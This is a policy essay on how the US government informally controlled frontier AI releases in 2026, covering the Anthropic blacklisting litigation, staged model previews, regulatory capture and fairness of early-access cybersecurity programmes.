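Londoño argues in the Cato Institute's article that the informal American system is in some ways worse than formal licensing, which Cato also opposes. A drug regulator must decide on technical grounds tied to particular risks, give reasons, and work within powers that Congress has defined. The White House, as Londoño describes it, only needs a legal tool, such as export controls or a supply-chain designation, to use against a company that refuses to cooperate. The company then has no decision to appeal.

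This is persuasive as a claim about accountability, because an informal request gives a court little to review. Such requests can also influence companies without any formal restriction, as when OpenAI staggered its release of GPT-5.6. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that companies may feel obliged to join the voluntary framework because refusing could bring national-security scrutiny and damage their reputations.

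Londoño is too generous to formal licensing. Londoño says that an established process guarantees due process, but also complains that the Food and Drug Administration can order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons. These claims can't both be quite right. The Civil Aeronautics Board's formal procedures didn't open the airline market either. A formal licence also applies to every product, including those nobody is worried about, and is rarely easy to repeal.

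Whether informal control does more harm overall than licensing depends partly on how often officials use it. Suppose companies release 20 frontier models in a year. If a licensing agency delays each by 60 days, users lose 1,200 model-days. If informal officials take one model offline for 19 days, users lose 19. These numbers are invented, and they exclude delays by companies that hold back a model because they fear a call from the White House. The comparison also depends on informal officials usually leaving companies alone. According to thezvi, Ball described the White House in late June as inclined to refuse until it had rules. A regime like that could cause as much delay as licensing, without its protections.

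The informal system is therefore probably worse for a company that officials dislike, because the company can neither predict nor contest their demands. A licence may well be worse for small developers, who can't afford months of review however fair it is. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. That would protect Anthropic from another surprise, but it could also suit a large company that can afford the paperwork. Cato's comparison is a good reason to put existing powers under rules, but a weaker reason to require a licence for every frontier model.

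### What the safeguards can reveal

A published standard is weak evidence of good faith if it is vague, because officials can interpret it differently for friends and enemies. A specific standard is somewhat better evidence, because anyone can check whether officials followed it.

An observer can learn more from a regulator's failure to publish its procedure than from publication, but how much more depends on how often honest regulators keep their procedures secret. Suppose 90 per cent of honest regimes would publish an unclassified procedure, against 60 per cent of captured or partisan ones. An observer who began with even odds should then be only 20 per cent confident that a secretive regime is honest. But if security fears mean that only 60 per cent of honest regimes would publish, against 40 per cent of the others, confidence should fall only to 40 per cent. People who disagree about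 the American framework may be disagreeing about these publication rates, which nobody has measured.

When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, the executive order was ten days old and officials still had seven weeks to finish the framework. An honest administration could easily have had no procedure ready by then, so we can infer little about motive from the lack of one. After August, officials had a finished document and were willing to show it to large companies, yet they refused to give the public even a redacted version. Security is a much better reason to withhold the tests than to withhold the entire seven-page framework, so the continued secrecy should lower confidence in the regime's good faith more than the original shutdown did. It still doesn't show which fault is present, because officials might keep the framework secret to help large laboratories, or merely to avoid criticism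 or keep their options open.

A right of appeal is better evidence of good faith than published standards, provided the reviewer can actually overturn a decision. An official who is using a restriction to punish a company gives up a lot by letting an independent body lift it within a week, whereas an honest official gives up much less, mainly some speed, and accepts the risk that the reviewer will make a mistake. Either official could offer an appeal to a colleague, with no deadline, and give up nothing. The most convincing sign would be a case in which a company on bad terms with the White House appealed, won, and got its model released on time.

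Appeals are also better at exposing unfair punishment than favouritism. A punished company has strong reason to appeal, and a written finding gives it specific claims to challenge. A favoured company will stay quiet, and although its competitors might complain if they have standing, they would need to know what terms it received, which the government has kept private.

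## Must every company be treated alike?

Treating every company alike can mean applying the same rule to all of them, deciding similar cases in the same way, or imposing a similar burden on each. Suppose a government requires every AI developer to run a $5 million safety programme. The rule is the same for everyone, but officials might approve a friend's programme in a week and question an enemy's for months. Even if officials review every programme fairly, the cost may put a start-up out of business while hardly affecting a very large company.

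Because companies differ, a regulator usually can't apply the same rule to all of them and also burden them equally. Even an honest regime will therefore fall short on at least one of these aims, and it should be judged by whether officials can justify the difference in rules or burdens by pointing to a difference in risk.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its contracts with every supplier of AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets on their own.

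On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it serve the military as an essential supplier. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

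A supplier that rejects a contract term normally just loses the contract, so Anthropic's punishment was extraordinary. The company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found that officials could have removed Claude from sensitive systems under ordinary procurement rules.

The comparison with other AI companies is less clear. Google, OpenAI and xAI also won Pentagon agreements in 2025 worth up to $200 million each, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, a description that also fits those companies' models. But Hegseth said the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's objections. If none of them refused the term, officials can argue that they treated no similar company better.

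### Two courts disagree

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the litigation.

One law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation under this law, together with the orders of 27 February, was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She relied on several facts:

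- Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page risk assessment. The Pentagon's regulations assign that job to its under secretary for intelligence.
- Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome, and cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the increased risk.
- On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.
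- The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, then dropped this and argued that the company might tamper with a future version.

The other law, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and it sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld the exclusion two to one on 25 September, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. The majority held that a supplier's motives don't matter under this law. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and it could use that control to limit what the military does. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.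 Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception, not at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly, and warned that any replacement supplier would face the same threat.

At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every company's models, so it can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The refusal explains it better. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential military software reserves control over its lawful uses.

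The two rulings are easier to reconcile if we consider each measure separately. An honest official worried about a supplier's restrictions might remove Claude from military systems, but would not forbid a contractor from buying Claude for its accounts department. The evidence of a grudge is therefore strong for the wider ban but weaker for the exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld.

Neither case is over. The government plans to appeal against Lin's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November.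 Morse expects the court to grant it because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law stays in force.

### The release of GPT-5.6

The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued the June directive that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, described the uncertainty that followed about whether officials had singled out Anthropic or would treat the whole industry this way. The government's next move concerned OpenAI.

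On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of conversations with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. The limited preview began on 26 June, and the government cleared the model for wider release on 8 July.

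| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Method | Export-control directive | Request |
| Immediate effect | Nobody could use it | Approved customers could use it |
| Length of the restriction | 19 days | 12 days |
| Stated concern | A reported jailbreak | Misuse of a very capable model |

### Retaliation, or a new policy?

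Anthropic clearly fared worse. One explanation is that officials who already disliked the company used a minor jailbreak as an excuse. The March designation makes this plausible. So does the government's decision to leave OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 on sale, since Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

But the government was not united against Anthropic. In September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A grudge at the Pentagon is only weak evidence of one at the Commerce Department, although both departments answer to a president who had publicly insulted the company.

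The other explanation is that officials feared a new class of models, and Anthropic was the first to release one. The dates fit this well. On 26 June, GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were both available only to organisations that officials had approved. Anthropic's Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, a week before the government cleared GPT-5.6. If officials mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, it is odd that they kept its closest rival's model restricted for that extra week.

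The difference in methods could also be innocent. Officials can stagger a release only before it happens, and they said Anthropic had turned down a request to pause. By the time officials approached OpenAI, the company had seen what happened to Anthropic, so officials had less need for a legal order.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a government with a consistent policy would restrict OpenAI's next strong model 80 per cent of the time. A government that only wanted to punish Anthropic might still restrict that model 30 per cent of the time, perhaps to look even-handed. Someone who began with even odds should be 73 per cent confident that the policy was real after seeing the restriction. Both explanations can be true, because officials can enforce a sincere policy more harshly against a company they dislike. The public evidence favours a real policy, possibly with some added harshness,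 over retaliation alone.

Models from Google, Meta and xAI could be a better test. Retaliation would look less likely if officials held back equally capable models from these companies for about as long, while favouritism would look more likely if they let one be released immediately. To compare them, an outsider would need each model's test results, the dates of its review and the terms its developer accepted. The government has not published this information. We could infer little from the three companies' silence, because a company that got an easy review has no reason to publicise it.

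### How the same rule can favour large companies

Regulation could help established companies even if the government decided every case fairly, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A developer needs lawyers, testers and secure facilities however many customers it has. A $5 million compliance programme costs 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 25 per cent for one with $20 million. If both normally keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the programme reduces the larger company's profit from $2 billion to $1.995 billion and turns the smaller company's $4 million profit into a $1 million loss.

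The large company may even profit from the rule. Suppose the programme drives out small rivals and the large company gains $100 million of their sales. At the same profit margin, it earns an extra $20 million, four times what it spent on compliance. It could therefore support the rule for selfish reasons even if the rule also made the public safer.

However, comparing compliance costs with revenue can exaggerate the burden on frontier developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of producing frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A start-up that has raised $1 billion to train a model may have almost no revenue, but a $5 million compliance cost is only half of one per cent of its budget. Fixed costs are a bigger threat to companies that a broad rule covers unnecessarily, such as a small firm that adapts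 another company's model for hospitals.

### What happened after the GDPR

The best-known evidence on this problem comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Websites often use outside vendors for advertising, measuring traffic and other services that involve personal data. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. One week after the law took effect, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent.

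Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. If four vendors have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the total is 3,000. If the smallest disappears and the others keep their relative sizes, the total rises by 19 per cent, to about 3,580. An increase of 17 per cent is therefore substantial, though it does not mean that the largest company gained 17 percentage points of market share.

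Christian Peukert and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022). They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. All the vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate of new entry. Privacy advocates might welcome some of those departures, but the fall in entry probably also deprived users of some apps they would have liked.

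These studies support the worry about uniform rules, with some qualifications. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising vendors. Peukert and colleagues found that websites the law didn't cover also changed their behaviour, which makes it hard to find an unaffected group for comparison. Small vendors lost business partly because websites chose to drop them, not only because they couldn't afford to comply. Something similar could happen in AI if cautious hospitals buy only from developers whose models the government has reviewed.

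The GDPR also shows why a gain for a large company isn't proof of capture. Google's share of some markets grew, but officials had apparently not set out to protect it. The French regulator fined Google €50 million under the law in January 2019.

### Different rules for different risks

Legislators can exempt small companies to reduce their burden, which is fair if those companies' models are less dangerous. But an attack on a hospital does the same harm whether the model used came from a start-up or a large company. Exemptions should therefore depend on how dangerous the models are, unlike the old Texas and Louisiana truck weight limits, which had nothing to do with road wear.

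Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that developers can estimate this number before training starts and that it is easier to measure than danger. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, and lets the European Commission add models below that threshold.

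California legislators tried two ways of correcting the compute threshold in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered more efficient models below that threshold if developers could expect them to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute had in 2024. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted models above the threshold that cost less to train.

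The early version dealt with a weakness that *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes. As algorithms become more efficient, developers can build highly capable models with less training compute, so a rule with a fixed compute threshold may treat every company below it alike and still miss models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

Regulators with access to a company's records can also verify its compute use more easily than the public can, so outsiders may not know whether officials are applying the threshold consistently.

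Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem for long. Suppose that training methods become three times more efficient each year. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, just above the EU's threshold, and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2027, well below it. If legislators kept lowering the threshold to cover these models, they would also cover many older, less efficient models that posed little danger.

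### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of trying to define dangerous models in advance. A law might cover any company whose annual spending on AI research or compute exceeds a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. They compare their approach to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

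Their case against compute thresholds begins with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It performed better when it had more computing power to work through a question, so training compute no longer fully measured its capability. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training compute, such as whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. A company could exploit unclear rules to stay just under the threshold, and states could set different rules.

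Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that lawmakers can use capability tests to decide which companies a law covers. Researchers still disagree about how to measure some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, and a dangerous ability may appear while a model is in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to learn about the risks before anyone can define them well. A company-wide law could also cover hazards that aren't tied to a single model, such as an employee who sabotages internal safety systems or the handling of secret training methods.

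| What brings a developer under the rule | Main strength | Main weakness | How officials could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can predict it before training | Misses efficient models | Interpreting what counts as training to suit a friend |
| Measured capability | Closest to the actual danger | Can come too late to govern training | Choosing secret tests that a disfavoured model will fail |
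| Company spending | Spares small firms from fixed costs | Misses a small firm with a dangerous model | Setting the amount between two rivals |

A spending threshold appeals to people worried about capture because established companies bear the cost of regulation and newcomers don't. But it works only if dangerous models stay expensive to develop. If a small team discovers a much cheaper training method, the law won't cover the team that regulators most need to examine. Officials could also set the threshold to target one company, although that is easier to spot than a biased interpretation of a secret test.

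The best arrangement probably uses both company spending and measured capability. Spending could determine who has to protect their models from theft, report accidents and let inspectors in. Capability could determine whether officials may restrict a particular release, whatever the developer's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for this, since they accept that some duties might depend on a model's properties. A small company would then avoid the routine costs unless it built something dangerous, which would give officials a good reason to treat it like a large one.

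### Foreign and open-weight models

No national government can apply its rules equally to every model its citizens might use. American officials can order Anthropic to withdraw a model, but they can't order a Chinese laboratory to submit one for testing. If Anthropic is right that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, the shutdown interrupted Anthropic's sales while attackers could still use Kimi to find those flaws.

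This limits how much officials can improve safety by restricting domestic companies, but it isn't a reason to drop domestic rules, because the most capable models may still come from companies that the government can reach. Before withdrawing a domestic model, officials should check what an attacker could do with the best model outside their control. They could also apply the same standard to American cloud companies that host foreign models. This would cover ordinary business use, although a determined attacker could still run a downloaded copy.

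Open-weight models are different because a developer can't take back the weights once it has published them. A customer-by-customer preview also makes little sense if every customer can copy the model. So officials have good reason to examine a very capable open-weight model more carefully before its release than a closed one. The drug regulator in Carpenter's model waits longer for a similar reason, since an approval is hard to reverse.

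OpenAI and Anthropic would also profit from stricter rules for open-weight models, which compete with their own. The details of a rule can help show whether it is meant to reduce risk or to protect those companies. A good-faith rule would apply extra scrutiny only above a set level of danger and allow weaker open models to be released without delay. A rule that burdened every open-weight model, including ones less capable than closed products already on sale, would look much more like a barrier to competition. The American framework has the opposite problem if, as Nolan's sources believe, it leaves out open-weight models altogether.

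### How much does equal treatment prove?

Applying the same rule to every company is very weak evidence of good faith. The 1977 requirement that every new coal-fired power station install scrubbers appealed to producers of dirty coal because it was uniform. A captured regulator can apply an expensive rule to everyone and still favor large companies if only small ones struggle to pay for it.

Lighter burdens for small, low-risk developers are evidence against entry-barrier capture, since a regulator that wanted to shelter large companies from competition would have little reason to offer them. They are poor evidence against corrosive capture or favouritism, because politicians may exempt small firms simply because voters like small firms, and a large company may use a sympathetic start-up to argue for an exemption that also benefits the large company.

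Whether a regulator decides similar cases alike is the most useful test, particularly for detecting favouritism, because an official who wants to punish an enemy or reward a friend must treat that company worse or better than others. But the test needs a comparable company, and companies can differ in ways that make honest decisions look unequal. For example, a regulator may need longer with an unfamiliar developer, or act faster against a model already in public use. Equal treatment is also little protection against capture by the whole industry, because officials can be equally lenient with every company.

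The strongest evidence of good faith would be a decision in a close case that went against the officials' political interests, such as quickly clearing a company the president has attacked or delaying one whose executives support him. The GPT-5.6 preview is modest evidence of this kind, because officials restricted Anthropic's main rival within two weeks of acting against Anthropic. The Pentagon's ban on contractors is stronger evidence against good faith, since the punishment was far more severe than a disagreement over contract terms required. The ban is weaker evidence about the officials who test and clear new models than about those who imposed it.

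## Can some companies fairly be given models early?

A company that has to wait for a new AI model may lose business to a rival that already has it, but there can be a good safety reason for the wait. If the people who maintain operating systems, browsers and power grids get the model before attackers do, they can use it to fix many flaws before anyone exploits them.

After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, write a patch and get users to install it, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes these later steps as the bottleneck. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers' exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). A head start therefore reduces risk only if the early users spend it on repairs. The head start is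 also temporary, since Anthropic expected in June that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

### Who got in

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners. Three are large cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four make hardware (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), and two sell security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others joined because they build or maintain critical software.

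In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them because an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it favours large organisations. Other organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

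OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for simulated attacks. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

These companies had commercial interests in their choices. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud services. But all three also build software that a very large share of the world uses, so someone choosing honestly, with no products to sell, would probably have picked them too.

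### The White House and the partner lists

According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC reported on 17 July that partner lists would need government approval, and its sources said that Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge. The White House denied that it approves releases, and an official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

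The evidence suggests that officials were clearing partners, whatever they called it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 approved organisations, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers. The records the government withheld in October included 28 messages in which it told AI laboratories which partners it had cleared. The denial could still be narrowly true if a company may legally release a model without asking, though a company that remembered the Fable 5 shutdown would hesitate to try.

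Gold Eagle's part in this is less certain. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces the clearinghouse to section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, but the provisions on trusted partners are in section 3. The White House's launch statement (2026) describes coordinating repairs and doesn't mention choosing who may use a model.

Officials may have good reasons to help choose which companies get models early. Intelligence agencies know which utilities foreign hackers are targeting, and an AI company choosing alone might favour its best customers. But Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government's role in choosing partners gives companies a competitive advantage for cooperating. If a developer refuses a review, its customers might struggle to get early access, and a customer might keep quiet about a policy it dislikes. It was also unclear in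 August whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### What early users gain

Companies that get a model early can fix their own systems sooner, and those that sell software can also get a head start on building products with it. In August Anthropic said it was working with security companies to put Mythos 5 into their products. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a similar programme at OpenAI for approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco.

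Partners also learn early what the model can do. A security company that has used a model for a month knows which of its services the model can replace, so it can change its prices or hiring before competitors know they need to. It has this advantage even if it is strictly banned from using the model in its products.

Their experience may also shape the final terms. Anthropic says conversations within the software industry and with governments informed the expansion of Glasswing. The Glasswing partners helping to draft Anthropic's jailbreak criteria can warn it about filters that interrupt useful work, but they may not notice a rule that is easy for them to follow but hard for a ten-person company.

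### A 21-day head start

In an example with invented numbers, partners get a model on day 0 and everyone else, including attackers, gets it on day 21. A bank needs 30 days to find and fix the serious flaws in its own software. A software company needs 60 days to build a security product using the model.

| | Partner | Excluded company |
|---|---|---|
| Bank finishes its repairs | Day 30 | Day 51 |
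| Days the bank is exposed after public release | 9 | 30 |
| Software company launches its product | Day 60 | Day 81 |

The excluded bank is exposed for 21 days longer than a partner bank. But both banks would have been exposed for 30 days if everyone had received the model on day 0, so staged access hasn't lengthened the excluded bank's exposure. The bank may even be safer, because partners will have repaired the operating systems and browsers it uses. It could still end up worse off if attackers concentrate on the banks that haven't finished their repairs, or study the partners' patches to learn how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them.

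The excluded software company is clearly worse off than it would be under a simultaneous release. Suppose customers sign 40 contracts between days 60 and 81, all with the partner, when the two companies would otherwise have won 20 each. If each contract is worth $50,000 a year for three years, the excluded company loses $3 million in sales. Some customers will also stay with the partner after their contracts end.

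Free patches would help the bank but do almost nothing for the software company, which needs either the model or a delay to its rival's product. But a delay would make hospitals wait until day 81 for the partner's product, which they could have bought on day 60.

The public release in the example is also more open than most. Fable 5's safeguards blocked some security work, so neither attackers nor excluded defenders got the full model in June. For those defenders, the partners' advantage lasted much longer than the wait for a public version.

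### One political party before an election

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives two hypothetical examples of abuses that secrecy would allow. In one, officials make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuse the Democratic National Committee. In the other, they hold back a company's model while a competitor in which the president has invested releases its own.

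In the election example, the Republicans would have a real security case for early access, because foreign hackers target political parties. Russian intelligence broke into the Democrats' systems in 2016. But the Democrats would have the same case. Officials who wanted only to protect the parties would give both of them access, perhaps through a restricted tool that scans for security flaws and can't write advertisements or analyse voters.

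The government also could not compensate the losing party afterwards. A bank can accept help with repairs, and a software company could in principle accept money, but nobody can undo a lost election. When the harm is irreversible, the only fair arrangement is to give both sides access on the same day or give neither side early access.

### Would a captured regulator accept the remedies?

Several measures could reduce the advantage of early access. Some help outsiders a great deal but are weak evidence of the regulator's motives, because a captured regulator could adopt them and still protect its favourites.

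Eligibility rules can be objective and specific. Under the *Cyber Verification Program*, which Anthropic expanded in October, a small testing firm without the usual accreditations can apply for the middle of three tiers if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and supplies evidence of recent work. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, but a rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

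The top tier is less open. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target date for a decision, while existing Glasswing members move into the tier automatically. An official who wanted to reward friends would dislike objective rules because they might exclude friends and admit enemies. But a regulator captured by large companies could accept objective rules if it got to choose them. A criterion such as "software that 100 million people depend on" is fairly objective but excludes almost every newcomer.

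**Reserved places for small organisations.** *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access and support over six months, with priority for defenders with few resources. A captured regulator would willingly reserve places for rural hospitals and water companies, which don't compete with the firms it protects, but would be more reluctant to reserve them for small security companies that do. Places for small competitors are therefore better evidence of good faith, provided that officials don't give them all to start-ups with political connections.

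**Limits on commercial use.** Both developers restrict their programmes to internal work by default. But Anthropic can separately approve a service that a partner sells to customers, and OpenAI runs its partner programme to allow such services. A complete ban on commercial use would protect excluded competitors but harm hospitals that have no security staff and rely on outside products. It would be better to let partners sell urgent repairs at any time but hold back new products until competitors have had the model for as long as the partners needed to build theirs. A captured regulator would resist this rule because it removes the most profitable part of the head start. The rule would be difficult to enforce because engineers would remember what they learned during the preview.

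**Shared patches and findings.** By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and everyone who uses the repaired software benefits. Anthropic has also started to give outsiders a model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns suggested patches, so the customer can't ask the model to write an attack. Sharing patches and findings is the most useful compensation for the excluded bank, but it is poor evidence of good faith, because favoured companies lose nothing when others install their patches and may gain customers.

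Publishing lists of partners would be little trouble for an honest regulator and would make favouritism much easier to detect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Withholding names could improve security, because thieves might attack a small partner to get at the model. But Anthropic named 11 partners in April, and officials could publish the rest after the public release, when there is less to steal. Until then, they could publish the number of partners of each size and in each industry. An official with something to hide would be uncomfortable with any of these disclosures, so the government's refusal to release its 28 messages counts against it, though only modestly while some of the models remain restricted.

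**Fees.** The regulator could charge partners for the head start and spend the money on security for outsiders. So far Anthropic has instead given partners free credits to use before it charges them $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. In the example, a $3 million fee would offset the partner's extra sales and remove most of its reason to lobby for a place. But the same fee would keep out small companies and discourage hospitals from making repairs. Only companies that sell products based on early access should pay, in proportion to those sales. A captured regulator would prefer a flat fee, because its large clients could afford it and their rivals couldn't. Any fee would also give whoever collects it a reason to prolong the preview.

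A preview for selected partners could end automatically on a fixed date unless officials publish a reason for extending it, with the details in a confidential annex. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 applies to the government's own early access, not to the partners' head start. GPT-5.6's preview lasted 12 days. Mythos partners had 63 days before the public got Fable 5, and 182 days before Anthropic opened applications for Mythos models to a wider group of security professionals. A rigid deadline might have been dangerous, because by Anthropic's account no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release in early June. But each extra week is worth money to the partners, so a captured regulator would want to be able to extend the preview without explaining why in public.

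### Equal disclosure and early statistics

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when companies gave favoured analysts important news before other investors. Under Regulation FD, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, a company that deliberately gives such news to analysts or investors must publish it at the same time. If the company discloses the news by accident, it must publish it promptly, normally within 24 hours. It may still tell people who have a duty to keep the news confidential, such as its lawyers, or who expressly agree to do so.

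The rule reduced the analysts' advantage. Andreas Gintschel and Stanimir Markov found that share prices moved 28 per cent less in response to analysts' reports after it took effect. But Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira found that small companies lost analysts' attention and had to pay more to raise money. Some selective disclosure also continued. The SEC accused AT&T executives of privately sharing information about the company's revenue with analysts at about 20 firms in 2016, and AT&T paid $6.25 million to settle the case in 2022.

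Regulation FD treats people differently according to what they will do with the information, and the same distinction is useful for deciding who gets an AI model early. A bank that uses the model to repair its own systems is like a lawyer who needs the news to do a job, while a software company that uses it to build a product is like an investor who will trade on the news. The comparison fails for companies that do both, such as Microsoft and Google. The timing also differs, because a model takes weeks to explore and an investor can read an announcement in minutes.

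Official statisticians have tried stricter controls. British ministers and officials used to see sensitive economic figures before the public did, so that they could prepare a response. A 2008 order limited this early access to 24 hours in most cases, and departments published lists of who had it. But market prices still tended to move before the announcements in the direction the figures would justify, which suggested that somebody was leaking the figures or trading on them. The Office for National Statistics stopped giving early access to its own figures in July 2017, and Alexander Kurov and colleagues found that these early price movements largely disappeared afterwards.

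American rules still let the president see the monthly jobs figures the evening before publication. On 1 June 2018, 69 minutes before a strong report came out, Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to the numbers. He didn't reveal a figure, but traders inferred from his enthusiasm that the report would be good.

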